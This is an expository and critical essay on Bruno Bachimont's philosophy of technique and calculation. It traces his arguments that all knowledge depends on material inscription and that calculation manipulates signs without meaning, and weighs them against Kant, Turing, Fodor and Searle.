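# Bruno Bachimont's "Le sens de la technique: le numérique et le calcul" (2010)

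## The book, its author and the work it grew from

*Le sens de la technique: le numérique et le calcul* ("The meaning of technique: the digital and calculation") is a work of philosophy by Bruno Bachimont, a French computer scientist and philosopher who teaches at the Université de technologie de Compiègne (UTC). Bachimont asks what happens to human knowledge when a calculating machine carries it. He holds that all knowledge depends on technique, which for him includes writing as well as machines. He argues that calculation manipulates signs without regard to their meaning. Because the digital turns texts, images and sounds into signs open to calculation, he considers it a new medium of thought, as writing once was.

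The Paris publisher Les Belles Lettres published the book in 2010, according to Bachimont's article on norms in digital systems, *La politesse du numérique* (2021). *L'herméneutique matérielle* (2018), Fabien Ferri's retrospective review of Bachimont's 1996 thesis, gives 2011, but the author's own date is safer.

### Medical programs and the 1996 thesis

Bachimont trained as an engineer and then earned two doctorates, one in computer science and one in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. He completed the computer science doctorate in 1990 at the University of Paris 6, under Gérard Sabah, and turned it into a book on control in knowledge-based systems, which came out in 1992 and again in 1994.

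A knowledge-based system is a program that solves problems in a specialist field by applying knowledge that people have written down. It usually has a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules, and an inference engine, a general procedure for working out what follows from them. For example, a medical system might have the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then suspect meningitis." When a nurse enters those two findings, the engine searches for rules whose conditions they match, finds this one, and adds "suspect meningitis" to its facts. The new fact may satisfy the condition of another rule, perhaps one that recommends a lumbar puncture, and the process continues until no rule applies. Control is the choice of what to do next when several rules apply at once. If the patient also has a cough, a rule about pneumonia may match too, and the program needs a policy for choosing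 between them.

The program would run exactly the same way if someone replaced "stiff neck" with "X17" throughout. People supply the medical knowledge before and after it runs. Before entering the finding, someone has to judge that the neck is stiff in the relevant way and not from an old injury. Afterward, someone has to know what a suspicion of meningitis obliges a hospital to do.

Bachimont then worked as an engineer in medical informatics, and Ferri reports that this work led him to question the artificial intelligence programme he had been trying to carry out. The result was a second doctorate, which he defended at the École Polytechnique on 24 May 1996 under the mathematician and epistemologist Jean Petitot. The thesis runs to 354 pages and remains unpublished. Its title refers to a passage from machines that think to machines that give people something to think about, and its subtitle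 is "Critique of formalism in artificial intelligence". Bachimont accepted that formal systems can run on machines but rejected the idea that formal relations are an adequate model of knowledge.

Ferri seems to overstate the case in calling the thesis a proof administered by practice. An engineer who builds medical systems is well placed to see where they run into problems, but Ferri describes no particular system that failed, and problems in one profession could not establish a general account of knowledge. Bachimont relied on philosophy as well as experience. In the second half of the thesis, he set out to explain why a computer artefact can produce new knowledge, drawing on Kant and Husserl. He took Kant's question of what makes a kind of knowledge possible and applied it to computing. He also applied Husserl's phenomenology, the study of how things come to have meaning for a consciousness,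 to knowledge in general.

Ferri finds two theses at the end of this work:

- Computing is a natural science, and its material object is calculation.
- Knowledge comes about only through a material inscription, of which it is the interpretation.

The claim that computing is a natural science implies that calculation is part of the material world and can be studied like other things in it. This is the more surprising of the two claims, since most people would class computing as mathematics or engineering. The claim about knowledge depends on the word "inscription", which means a material form, such as a written text, that someone can interpret as expressing knowledge. The marks in a patient's file, for example, are only ink on paper until a reader interprets them as being about a patient.

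Ferri then joins the two by reasoning that if calculation is a material object, it can serve as a new support, a material that carries inscriptions as paper and film do. Running calculations on computers then makes new knowledge possible. Bachimont called this project "material hermeneutics", hermeneutics being the theory of interpretation.

The two theses together imply that a calculating machine can carry knowledge, but not that it can help people think anything they could not have thought with paper. For that, Bachimont also needs the claim that the material of a support shapes the knowledge people draw from it, which he supplied in what he calls the theory of the support.

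### From rules to archives

The theory took its full form in Bachimont (2004), *Arts et sciences du numérique*. This was his habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral research, which he defended at Compiègne on 12 January 2004. By then he was working with very different material. O'Reilly's *Author Presentation*, a publisher's notice for a later collective volume, lists posts as research director and scientific adviser at the Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA), which keeps the archives of French radio and television, and as research director at UTC and at Sorbonne University. In his 2004 acknowledgements, Bachimont credits INA and UTC with the problems that prompted his ideas. He also acknowledges a personal debt to Bernard Stiegler, a philosopher of technique. Stiegler and the linguist François Rastier sat on the juries for both his 1996 thesis and his habilitation.

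A television archive makes visible a problem of interpretation that a rule base can hide. The meningitis rule starts out as words, but somebody has to describe news footage before anyone can search it by subject. Half of the habilitation deals with practical work of this kind. One long chapter covers ontologies, which in computing are structured inventories of the concepts in a field. Another covers documents, including the indexing of sound and video and the archiving of the Web.

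In his earlier work, Bachimont also assessed artificial intelligence. He dates the field from the Dartmouth summer school of 1956 and describes it as an attempt to treat intelligence as a natural phenomenon with its own laws. He considers its approaches often reductive, and says researchers responded by building systems to assist intellectual work instead of explaining the mind. In his view, the idea of the computer as a model of the mind was becoming less influential, but the digital had come to unify all the instruments of knowledge. The digital can do this without the computer being a model of the mind, so his later philosophy can give computers great weight while denying that they offer a model of thought.

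From here he redefines his own discipline, knowledge engineering, which builds computer systems that record, organise and exploit human knowledge. He argues that the name is misleading if taken literally, because knowledge is not an object and so cannot be engineered. Engineers build supports, which become inscriptions of knowledge only when people interpret them in some context. The discipline therefore needs the natural sciences and mathematics to construct its devices, and what he calls the sciences of culture to criticise their use. Logic can establish that the meningitis rule fires whenever its conditions hold, but someone has to study a particular ward to find out what its doctors do with the word "suspect", and the findings may not apply at another hospital. Bachimont accepts this because the sciences of culture, as he understands them, make variation between contexts intelligible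 and do not yield repeatable laws.

### Technique, technology and engineering

English speakers tend to say "technology" for nearly everything that Bachimont discusses. French has *technique* and *technologie*, and he uses them for different things.

In the habilitation, Bachimont defines *technique* as any way of putting together the elements of an activity when the agent, an individual or a group, has an idea of the effects, even without any science. Following Stiegler, he regards technique in this sense as a mark of the human, because people change by equipping their bodies and surroundings, while plants and animals change biologically. *La politesse du numérique* emphasizes the thing more than the agent. It describes technique as a material configuration that prescribes what people must do to reach a given end, so that they can repeat it. His philosophy of knowledge mostly relies on this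 second sense, in which technique is anything whose material structure prescribes and guides repeatable actions. For example, the boxes on a printed admission form lead the nurse through the same questions in the same order for every patient.

The two formulations differ slightly. A trick of mental arithmetic is a deliberate arrangement of steps with a foreseen effect, so it is a technique by the 2004 definition, but it is hard to identify a material structure that prescribes it. The difference matters because the claim that all knowledge depends on technique is easier to defend when "technique" is defined more loosely.

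Bachimont uses *technologie* to mean technique that applies scientific knowledge. He notes that French writers also use the word for the study of techniques. The ethnologist André-Georges Haudricourt, for instance, wanted to classify objects by their real historical kinship, much as naturalists classify species. In another tradition, which Bachimont associates with the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, *technologie culturelle* is the study of how technical and social change affect each other.

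Bachimont cites the dictionary *Le Petit Robert*, which dates the French word *ingénierie* to 1964 and derives it from the English "engineering". It means carrying a technical project through while considering all its aspects, including the economic, social and financial ones. A ward's habit of checking every feverish patient's neck is a technique, and a diagnostic program based on formal logic is a piece of technology. Engineering covers the program as well as who will pay for it, who will enter the findings, and whether the doctors will use it.

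### What belongs to the book and what to the texts around it

Ferri states that two books came out of the habilitation. *Ingénierie des connaissances et des contenus* appeared in 2007, with a subtitle that places the digital "between ontologies and documents", the subjects of the habilitation's second part. *Le sens de la technique* followed in 2010. Its title points to the first part, where Bachimont discusses technique in relation to science and culture, then the material inscription of knowledge, including its digital form. The titles make it likely that each book grew from one part, though Bachimont may have revised the material in the six years between the habilitation and the second book.

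In *La politesse du numérique*, Bachimont himself cites the 2010 book for the claim that the essence of technique is to arrange matter so that blind necessity, working through the parts of a device, achieves an arbitrarily chosen end. He adds that Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. In a weight-driven clock, for example, the weight falls because it must, whatever the hour, and the clockmaker arranges the wheels so that its fall turns a hand at the right speed. The necessity is hypothetical because it depends on a chosen end; if someone wants to know the time, the wheels must be arranged this way. Bachimont's habilitation thesis already has a section on reproducibility and hypothetical necessity, so the book and the thesis plainly share this theme.

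The dated evidence for the other main ideas comes from the surrounding texts. The thesis that knowledge is the interpretation of a material inscription goes back to 1996, and Bachimont repeats it in 2004 as a central claim of his habilitation. "Computational reason", his name for the ways of thinking that the digital support may make possible, appears in the habilitation's title and again in the subtitle of a 2008 chapter in English, "Formal Signs and Numerical Computation", which PhilPeople's *Bruno Bachimont* lists among his publications.

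Some of Bachimont's formulations came after the book. Bachimont (2016) describes the digital as a milieu as well as a technique, meaning that it surrounds people and also stands between them, connecting them. In *La politesse du numérique* he ties the blindness of calculation to ethics. He argues that the general principles of calculation are neutral because they ignore meaning, but that the formats designers choose for actual systems are not, because they make some actions easier than others. He was still working on code and interpretation in 2023, when he contributed a chapter on what he calls the amnesia of the trace to *Les philosophies des techniques*.

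The habilitation, which is free to read online, gives the reasoning at greater length than any of the other texts. It is good evidence of what Bachimont thought in January 2004. He very likely still held the same general positions in 2010, since they recur steadily before and after that year, but it is less certain that he defended each of them in the book with the same arguments.

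## Why Bachimont holds that all knowledge depends on technique

In his 2004 habilitation, Bachimont reduces technique to the device, an arrangement of parts in space that determines a sequence of events in time. He then argues that knowledge needs something similar if it is to last. The 2010 book may word these steps differently.

### Devices

Bachimont's example is the four-stroke engine. The cylinder, piston and valves are arranged so that they can move only in certain ways and in a certain order. The engine therefore repeats one cycle, in which it takes in fuel and air, compresses them, burns them and expels the exhaust. Anyone who understands the layout can tell from the stationary engine what it will do when it runs. In that sense the layout is a programme that the running engine carries out.

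People want devices because they do not know what the future holds. Bachimont traces the need to plan back to mortality, since people know that they will die but not when or how. A device removes a little of the uncertainty because it produces the same result from the same starting conditions, so the maker's forecast comes true. Bachimont remarks that "it works" essentially means that it works as it did before.

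Bachimont credits this analysis mainly to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that modern technique treats nature as a stock to draw on. A windmill uses the wind as it comes, whereas a power station on the Rhine turns the river into a supply of water pressure. French translators call this attitude *arraisonnement*, a word for stopping a ship at sea to inspect it. But Bachimont thinks people force the future to conform more than they do nature. He also thinks Heidegger neglected culture. Heidegger concluded that technique is autonomous and beyond human control. Bachimont accepts some autonomy, because devices form systems and come to depend on one another, but he insists that technique remains a human activity.

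That disagreement shows in his distinction between two kinds of coherence. A device has internal coherence if it works as it should under the laws of nature, and experts can settle whether it does. It has external coherence if it fits the setting in which people use it. The meningitis program, for example, may apply its rules perfectly and still fail on a ward where no nurse has time to enter the findings. Bachimont says that there is no expertise about external coherence, only more or less rigorous argument. This seems too strong, because people who study workplaces professionally can count how many nurses enter the findings. But no count can settle whether the program is worth the nurses' time, and he is right that engineers have to deliberate about that with everyone else.

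### Knowledge, technique and inscription

Bachimont defines knowledge as the capacity to perform an action in order to reach a goal. He admits that any opening definition risks assuming what he wants to prove, so he keeps this one vague and expects to revise it. The action can be driving in a nail or proving a theorem. Because knowledge is the capacity rather than any single performance, someone who finds a proof by luck does not yet know how to prove the theorem.

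Theoretical knowledge fits the definition because stating something is also an action. On this view, understanding a text means being able to put it in one's own words. Not all knowledge can become explicit, since putting something into words is itself a skill. A mathematician who explained how she finds her proofs would be using another skill to do so, and explaining that skill would require yet another, without end.

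The chapter on knowledge uses "technique" in its material sense, in which a structure prescribes actions. "Prescribes" here means only that the structure makes some actions easier than others. A jug's handle, for example, makes it easier to lift the jug in one way, but people remain free to do something else. Bachimont's account of devices is stricter, contrasting the industrial device, which runs without anyone having to interpret it, with the craftsman's hammer, which only suggests a use. By the definition in the chapter on knowledge, the hammer is fully technical too. Bachimont therefore moves from machines that fix a result to objects that only favour an action, and his argument about knowledge relies on this looser notion.

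Bachimont broadens the term "inscription" in the same way. For him, a structure that allows people to repeat an action is the inscription of the corresponding knowledge, even if it bears no writing. He calls it an instrument if it guides action on things, as a hammer does, and a semiotic inscription if it guides work with representations, as a page of text does. The central thesis of his theory of the support is that a support's physical properties and the format of the marks on it condition what people can understand from the inscription.

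### The argument from memory

Bachimont gives a short argument that all knowledge depends on technique:

1. Knowledge is the power to repeat an action.
2. Repetition requires memory.
3. Memory requires a material structure that lasts.
4. A material structure that prescribes repetition is technical.
5. Therefore, all knowledge depends on technique.

Bachimont illustrates the link between technique and memory with electric shears that require the user to keep both hands on the handle. Because of this design, the user no longer has to remember to keep clear of the blades and can concentrate on the shape of the hedge. He concludes that every technical device is an aid to memory.

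The example shows that a technical object can make up for knowledge its user lacks, but Bachimont needs it to show that knowledge cannot exist without technical objects. The designer of the shears knew the safety rule. A gardener who has only ever used these shears may never have learned it, and could lose a finger with an older pair.

Bachimont's premise that knowledge is a power to repeat does not require that knowledge be true. A pupil who has learned the wrong date for a battle can repeat it as reliably as the right one. Bachimont could answer that the pupil's goal was to give the correct date, but then the requirement of truth comes from the goal rather than from the capacity to repeat. His argument, however, needs only the weaker claim that people can use what they know more than once.

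The claim that repetition requires memory is hard to dispute, at least for deliberate actions. Even someone who works out an answer afresh each time has to remember the method.

Bachimont moves too quickly from memory to matter. He equates persistence in time with a spatial structure that is independent of time. But some early computers stored data as pulses of sound circulating through a tube of mercury. The data lasted because the pulses kept moving, and the tube looked the same whatever data it held. This example refutes the claim about spatial structure, but not the claim that memory needs some material support. Materialists will accept the second claim, but people who believe in an immaterial mind will not, and Bachimont's argument gives them no reason to change their view.

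Bachimont's conclusion depends mostly on what "technical" means. He allows the memory to be internal, and accepts that the living body must then count as a technical object, though a peculiar one. The trick of mental arithmetic seemed to have no material structure to prescribe it, but on this view the structure is in the body of the person who calculates. The same reply answers every other counterexample, including a child who recognises her mother's face without any artefact. If "technical" meant "made by people", the conclusion would be bold, but the child's case suggests it would probably be false. Once a trained nervous system counts as technical, the conclusion means little more than that knowledge has a material basis.

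So the conclusion depends on how widely he defines his terms. The argument does not establish two claims that are more interesting. One is that people could have very little of their present knowledge without supports outside the body, which is plausible but not a claim about all knowledge. The other is the central thesis of the theory of the support, that different supports make different things intelligible. Counting the body as one support among several even helps here, because it invites comparison. Bachimont notes that the body is alive, so what it retains changes as it changes, and that it is private, so nobody can share a memory without first expressing it in some common code. A page is neither alive nor private. Whether such differences shape what people can think is a question for history and anthropology, and he appeals to both.

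### Which came first?

Bachimont also says that knowledge arises from technique, which is stronger than saying that it depends on technique. The argument from memory cannot show this, because people may discover things first and record them afterwards. Whoever made the first stone tool presumably already knew something about stones.

He replies that neither comes first, borrowing the idea of a transductive relation from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technique. A relation is transductive if the things it relates do not exist before it. Writing is a fair example, since scratches on clay only count as writing once someone can read them, and nobody can read until there is writing. The marks and the skill must therefore have developed together.

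But Bachimont makes it hard to understand how this process begins. He concedes that no criterion separates a technical environment from a merely material one. The same surroundings are technical for someone who follows what they prescribe and merely material for someone who ignores it. But a person can follow a prescription only if they are already able to act on it, and Bachimont counts that ability as knowledge. Knowledge therefore depends on something technical, which is technical only for someone who already has knowledge. The idea of joint development describes this mutual dependence well once it exists, but does not explain how it started.

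Bachimont calls his theory a systematic body of hypotheses for organising research, and leaves it to future work in philosophy, communication studies and computing to confirm, refute or modify them. A few pages later he says he can already prove from his definitions that knowledge has a technical origin. The two statements are consistent only if the proof shows what the definitions imply and the evidence for adopting them is still to come.

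### The argument from Kant

Bachimont's better defence starts from Immanuel Kant, whose work he had already drawn on in his 1996 thesis. In 2004 he used Kant to give technique a more specific role than storage.

Impressions reach the mind one after another. Someone listening to a melody hears one note at a time, and by the third note the first has gone. Kant held that the mind needs three operations, which he called syntheses, to unify such a succession. In apprehension, the mind runs through the notes and holds them together. In reproduction, the imagination brings back earlier notes as later ones arrive. In recognition, a concept serves as the rule for what to bring back and how to connect it, so that the listener hears a tune rather than separate notes.

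Kant inferred that these operations must occur, since otherwise there could be no knowledge, and he attributed them to a structure of the mind that never changes. Bachimont rejects the idea that this structure stands outside history and culture, but he agrees with Kant that experience alone cannot explain how science arrives at necessary truths. He therefore looks for a "local necessity", a source of rules that can vary between periods and cultures, and proposes the tool as that source. People make tools differently in different places, but each tool's structure favours a certain order of action, whoever uses it.

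A tool can also perform each synthesis. A written page performs apprehension by presenting together the words that speech delivers one by one. A sound recording repeats a speech that listeners would otherwise have to recall in imagination. Recording equipment also partly takes over the concept's role of selecting what to keep, because a microphone that captured every noise in the room would drown out the voice.

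This answers the charge of triviality better than the argument from memory does. If tools differ in what they gather, repeat and select, people who use different tools should come to know different things, and someone could investigate whether they do. In *Traces, calcul et interprétation*, Bachimont (2016) still describes writing as gathering in one space what speech scatters in time. He then treats the digital as a further kind of synthesis and cites the 2010 book there, so the book very probably contains some version of the argument.

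Bachimont considers the objection that two people can hear different things on the same compact disc, so the tool cannot fully determine what they hear. Perhaps the tool only prepares material for Kant's unchanging mind. He replies that people always use tools through their bodies, which also retain and select. Pianists retain pieces in their fingers, and earlier hearings of a symphony affect what a listener notices next time. He attributes the differences between listeners to their bodies and histories, so he sees no need for a pure reason behind them.

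The argument still has two gaps. First, the body now does much of the unifying, and it is technical only in the wide sense that caused the earlier problem. A neuroscientist could accept the whole account of the pianist without using the word "technique". Second, Kant also thought that the syntheses presuppose a single consciousness to which all the impressions belong. Bachimont complains that Kant thereby assumes the unity he set out to explain, but the tool takes over only the three syntheses, and Bachimont offers nothing technical to supply this underlying unity.

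I am least persuaded by local necessity.

The layout of a page may lead people to read its words in a certain order, but that does not explain why seven and five make twelve for people who have never seen the page. Kant wanted to account for truths that hold everywhere, whereas Bachimont explains why knowledge varies and leaves unclear how necessities that are each tied to particular tools could produce anything universal.

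Bachimont takes the formula behind this argument, that technique is both constituted and constituting, from Bernard Stiegler. People make their techniques, which in turn make people what they are. The two philosophers differ, however, on what counts as technical. Stiegler calls technical memory "tertiary retention", by which he means memory held in artefacts outside the body, as opposed to what a living person retains. Bachimont counts the body itself as a technical object. His thesis therefore covers more cases, though it is less informative about artefacts than Stiegler's.

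### Between determinism and neutrality

Bachimont holds that tools can take over operations of the mind without controlling what people think. He disagrees with Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who feared something like this control from sound film because they believed it left viewers no room for imagination. A film sets the pace at which viewers take it in, whereas a book lets readers set their own, but each film viewer's body still retains and selects different things. Bachimont regards this as a basic element of human freedom.

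Bachimont argues similarly about society. Technical determinists hold that techniques determine how societies and ways of thinking develop, and he cites histories that attribute economic upheaval to a new kind of harness, and changes in warfare and social rank to the stirrup. He contrasts these with a study of water mills by the historian Marc Bloch, which suggested that the harness was more a consequence of social change than its cause. Social determinists hold instead that societies adopt the techniques that preserve existing patterns or powers. Others consider technique neutral. The sociologist Dominique Wolton, for example, argues that the basic conditions of human communication stay the same whatever the equipment.

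Bachimont holds that a new technique changes what people can think and exchange but does not determine what they will do with it. It can also change the standards by which they judge the result. Once a hospital has searchable records, for example, a doctor who cannot find last year's test results has failed by a standard that hardly applied when notes were kept on paper in boxes. The position is sensible but hard to test, because it is compatible with a society changing or not changing after an invention. To test it, a historian would need to say in advance which new possibilities a given support opens, then look for societies that had the support but did not use those possibilities.

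The debate also concerns how much importance to give to the use of technology. Steiner (2017) finds that sociological approaches focus too much on use, and turns to Simondon for an alternative. Bachimont's two kinds of coherence allow for both sides, since users do not choose how a device works, but its place in their lives is not determined by this alone.

In his later article on politeness, Bachimont treats technology as neutral only in a limited sense. A technical system determines what people can do, not what they ought to do. The shears require a two-handed grip, but a gardener can use them to trim his own hedge or ruin a neighbour's. They still make some actions easier than others, so they are not completely neutral. The designer's intentions do not fully determine which actions a system favours, because some of these become apparent only after people start using it.

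## Calculation as the manipulation of signs without their meaning

Bachimont's account of calculation goes back to the German mathematician David Hilbert, who tried in the early twentieth century to give mathematics secure foundations. Mathematicians had found paradoxes in set theory and disagreed about which arguments involving infinity they could trust. Hilbert proposed writing every axiom as a string of symbols and every step of reasoning as a rule for making new strings from old ones. Anyone could then check a proof by comparing the shapes of the symbols. Mathematicians would still understand their theorems, but the correctness of a proof would no longer depend on what they took the symbols to mean.

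### From Hilbert's symbols to Turing's machine

The logician Gottlob Frege wanted a notation that described one definite subject, such as arithmetic. In his 2016 article, Bachimont emphasises that the formalists instead started with axioms that fix how the symbols relate to one another. People may later find objects that fit those relations.

Hilbert also wanted the system to prove or refute every mathematical statement, and he wanted an elementary proof that it would never produce a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that neither was possible. In any consistent system that has mechanically checkable proofs and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted. Such a system also cannot prove its own consistency. It already includes the elementary methods Hilbert had in mind, so they cannot prove its consistency either.

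Hilbert had also asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether a given statement follows from the axioms. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing showed that there is none, and to do so he had to define exactly what a mechanical procedure is. Ferri sees Turing's machine as the end product of a long reflection on people's relation to pencil and paper. Someone calculating by rote looks at one symbol at a time and remembers which stage they have reached. The symbol and the stage determine what they write, where they look next and which stage follows. Turing replaced the person with a table of instructions and the paper with a tape divided into squares.

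Suppose the tape holds three strokes, a blank square and two more strokes. In stage one, the machine moves right until it reaches the blank, writes a stroke there and enters stage two. In stage two, it moves right to the next blank, steps back one square and enters stage three. In stage three, it erases the stroke on that square and stops. The tape now holds five strokes in a row. People who read strokes as numbers can say the machine has added three and two, but someone else could read them as fence posts and say it has closed a gap in a fence.

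Hilbert's programme therefore failed as a foundation for mathematics, but his idea of rules that anyone can follow without understanding became the basis of computing. In *L'IA, le brin d'herbe, la caresse et le regard*, Bachimont (2020) defines calculation in these terms, as requiring tokens that a machine can tell apart, rules that depend only on a token's type, and a space in which tokens have positions. Chess meets this definition, so a bottle cap can replace a lost rook.

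Bachimont (2021), in *La complexité herméneutique à l'épreuve du calcul*, goes further and denies that a digital token is a sign at all. He calls it a *calculus*, Latin for "pebble". Frege's symbols describe one domain and Hilbert's can describe many, but a pebble in a calculation describes nothing. He calls the digital "autothetic", meaning that it posits only itself, and cites the 2010 book for this.

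### The two separations

In *Le numérique comme milieu*, Bachimont (2015) says that two separations characterise the digital. The material separation makes a digital symbol independent of its physical carrier. A DVD stores a file as pits and bumps and a hard disk stores it as magnetic states, but people call it the same file because both carriers code the same 0s and 1s. The semantic separation makes the symbol independent of any particular interpretation, so the same sequence of 0s and 1s can serve as an image or a sound.

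A single byte, a group of eight binary digits, shows how this works. As a binary number, 01000001 is 64 plus 1, or 65. In ASCII, a standard code for characters, it is the capital letter A. In an image with 256 shades of grey, it is a dark grey. If a program now adds 32 to the byte, the same operation has three different results:

| Reading | 01000001 | 01100001 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 65 | 97 |
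| Letter | A | a |
| Shade, from black to white | about a quarter of the way | over a third of the way |

The circuit does the same thing each time. Whether it has done a sum, changed a capital to a small letter or lightened a pixel depends on the surrounding program and the people who use it. Bytes usually come with a format that determines how they are read, and according to an abstract on PhilPapers, Bachimont holds that format turns bits into meaningful entities. But the label indicating the format also consists of bytes, and a program can use it only if someone has already decided how to read it.

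The semantic separation is weaker for long files than for single bytes. Decoding a novel's file as a picture will almost certainly give a grey blur, while decoding it as text gives sentences. Codebreakers rely on patterns of this kind to read messages in codes nobody has explained to them. Bachimont is right that nothing in the digits makes a machine choose the sensible reading. But his 2015 claim that the digital symbol has no link with whatever produced it is exaggerated, because the order of the symbols preserves much about their source.

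### The gap between computation and meaning

A machine builds larger units out of the smallest ones a format allows, such as characters or pixels. In the 2021 article, Bachimont argues that readers instead go from the whole to the parts. They have to know what kind of document they are reading before they can tell what a word means in it. In a hospital record, "the patient denies chest pain" means only that the patient reports none, whereas "denies" in a police statement might hint at a lie.

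Bachimont concludes that calculation and interpretation differ in kind, so better algorithms and more data cannot turn one into the other. A larger collection of texts allows a closer approximation of interpretation, but the collection never includes the situation in which somebody reads a text.

Bachimont accepts one of the two principles that, according to Ferri, artificial intelligence took from formalism, and rejects the other. He accepts the principle of effectiveness, that formal systems can run because they consist of operations, since this is simply a property of such systems. He rejects the principle of modelling, that the knowledge in a statement corresponds to the formal relations that structure its content. Ferri traces this second principle to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted to base knowledge on logic and observation. The meningitis program depends on the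 first principle to run, but only the second would justify saying that it contains what a doctor knows about meningitis.

His argument about tacit knowledge supports the rejection. If putting a skill into words takes another skill, an expert who dictates rules to an engineer always relies on something the rules leave out. He makes a similar argument about data in 2021. An engineer can record that a note comes from a hospital, but this record is more data, with its own unrecorded context.

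The regress is a strong objection to the idea that experts could write down everything they know. It is a much weaker objection to machine learning, in which a program adjusts numerical weights until it performs well on examples. Nobody has to put the resulting ability into words, just as a cyclist doesn't have to explain how to balance. People never complete the regress either. They stop explaining and rely on their skills, and the argument gives no reason why a machine could not do the same.

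### Fodor and Searle

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor described calculation much as Bachimont does but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In 1980 he argued that mental processes are computations and therefore respond only to the form of the mind's representations. For example, someone who believes a glass contains water will drink from it even if it contains gin. He concluded that psychologists can study thinking through its formal structure and set aside how thoughts relate to the world.

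Fodor's position relies on the fact that formal relations between signs can match the relations between their meanings. A rule can derive "B" from "A or B" and "not A" by their shape alone, yet whenever the premises are true, so is the conclusion. A process can therefore make no use of meaning and still be related to it. Bachimont tends to conflate making no use of meaning with being unrelated to it, as when he says in 2021 that calculation has nothing to do with the paths interpretation takes. He could reply that logicians chose the rule because they understood "or" and "not". That is true of logic, but evolution and learning shaped the brain without any such understanding, and no engineer writes the weights of a neural network.

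Bachimont's argument about context is the stronger one. Fodor himself later conceded that computation, as he understood it, could not easily explain reasoning that draws on everything a person believes. This is close to Bachimont's point about readers who go from the whole to the parts.

The American philosopher John Searle made an argument that is easy to mistake for Bachimont's. He imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows English instructions for answering one set of Chinese characters with another. Chinese speakers outside find his answers perfectly good, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a program's rules for handling symbols (its syntax) are not enough for meaning (semantics). He attributed understanding to the causal powers of the brain, whereas Bachimont, in his theory of the support, attributes it to what people do with material inscriptions.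 They also disagree about calculation. Searle later argued that a physical process is a computation only relative to an observer, but Bachimont's 1996 thesis treats calculation as a material object that natural science can study.

### Can a machine interpret by reinscribing?

In the habilitation, Bachimont holds that consciousness has no interior and only reinscribes. On this view, people understand a page by producing further inscriptions from it, in speech, on paper or in the body, which he counts as a support for inscription. But a machine that summarizes a patient's file also produces one inscription from another. If a doctor who summarizes the same file is only reinscribing it, it is hard to say what the machine's summary lacks.

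Bachimont could answer that the machine follows rules that ignore meaning, but the doctor's summary also depends on nerve cells that respond only to the chemistry and electricity around them. In 2021 Bachimont considers a similar objection, that data in the brain stand in for what the senses deliver, just as data in a machine do. He replies that a difference in experience remains. When people touch someone, it is immediately evident to them that they are touched in return. A machine could only represent this fact formally and infer that someone else is there.

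This reply seems to give up the original claim. If interpretation requires something to be evident to someone, then consciousness does more than reinscribe, and it again has something very like an interior.

Bachimont has another reply, which fits his theory better. A living being is at the centre of its own situation. It reacts to what is near, perceives what is farther off and can move towards it, and human beings also use words for what is absent. Living things strive to stay alive, so their surroundings matter to them, whereas a machine has no desire. A doctor's summary belongs to a life in which a missed diagnosis has consequences for her as well as for the patient. This reply doesn't require a hidden interior. But it makes meaning depend on being alive, so the argument no longer rests on the blindness of calculation. Someone would still have to show that no artificial system could have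 needs of its own.

The article on artificial intelligence tries to show this with three enigmas: a blade of grass, a caress and an exchange of glances. In each, according to Bachimont, the interaction comes first and forms the things that interact, while calculation must start with ready-made tokens. For example, the organs of a plant exist only as parts of the plant they keep alive. But he concedes that these remain enigmas for people too. Until someone explains how a blade of grass works as a whole, it is too early to say that no explanation could be computational.

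### Data analysis and the "nominalisation" of culture

Bachimont's test case is the analysis of very large and varied collections of data. He compares it with measurement in physics, where the same theory guides how people build an instrument and how they interpret its readings. For example, the physics of heat explains why mercury expands, and therefore what a thermometer shows.

In the 2015 article, Bachimont identifies three breaks in data analysis where physics has continuity. Suppose analysts combine pharmacy receipts, Web searches and hospital notes to map an epidemic. First, they treat the records alike, although people produced them for unrelated purposes, so the data lose their connection to their origin. Second, the statistical method would work on any table of the right shape, so the processing has no special connection with the data. Third, the map follows conventions of colour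 and layout that do not come from the calculation, and viewers interpret it using habits learned from other maps.

Bachimont does not want to abolish the breaks, because they also make the method powerful. Analysts can combine facts that separate disciplines would have kept apart, and a map lets people take in the result of more calculations than anyone could follow. But the breaks make it hard to say what the result is knowledge of.

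He compares this change to an earlier one brought about by medieval nominalists, who held that a general word such as "humanity" names no entity beyond individual humans. In his account, this view broke the link between the structure of language and the structure of nature, and left room for measurement and mathematics. He thinks data analysis now offers a "nominalisation" of the sciences of culture, in which correlations between data replace understanding through language.

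Bachimont argues that such analysis goes too far because it loses the humanity of the facts it deals with. Statistics on the price of bread before the French Revolution explain nothing to someone who has never been hungry and cannot see why the price would send people into the streets. He argues that the analysis also does not go far enough, because analysts stop at properties of their models when they should also recover what the facts meant to the people involved. A historian could accept this and still point out that the statistics might explain why riots broke out in one town and not the next, which hunger alone does not.

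People also react to what others say about them. If the city publishes the epidemic map, residents may avoid the worst streets and make the map wrong. In 2021 Bachimont called this hermeneutic complexity and said that calculation cannot model it the way it models a physical system. The claim is persuasive as a warning against treating a forecast about people like a forecast of the tides, though analysts can take some reactions into account.

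Bachimont's boldest claim, in the 2016 article, is that data analysis can only teach people what they already know. He takes this from the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how you can recognise what you are looking for if you do not already know it. Since the data no longer show where they came from, Bachimont says, analysts can make sense of a pattern only by matching it to prior knowledge. But they can also test the pattern, and if the map correctly predicts in which district people will fall ill next week, the analysts have learned something before anyone can explain it. Bachimont's claim is plausible only if learning means understanding why, and he separates understanding from the power to predict. His remedies are more useful than this claim. He wants analysts to state their hypotheses about where the data came from, and to be able to trace a feature of the display back to the records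 behind it.

Bachimont returned to the theme in "The paradigm of code", his 2023 chapter for *Les philosophies des techniques*, which divides knowledge into ages of resemblance, causality and codification. The "amnesia of the trace" in its subtitle recalls the first of the breaks. A footprint is a trace because something caused it, but once someone turns it into data, the calculation takes no account of the cause.

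### Artificial intelligence

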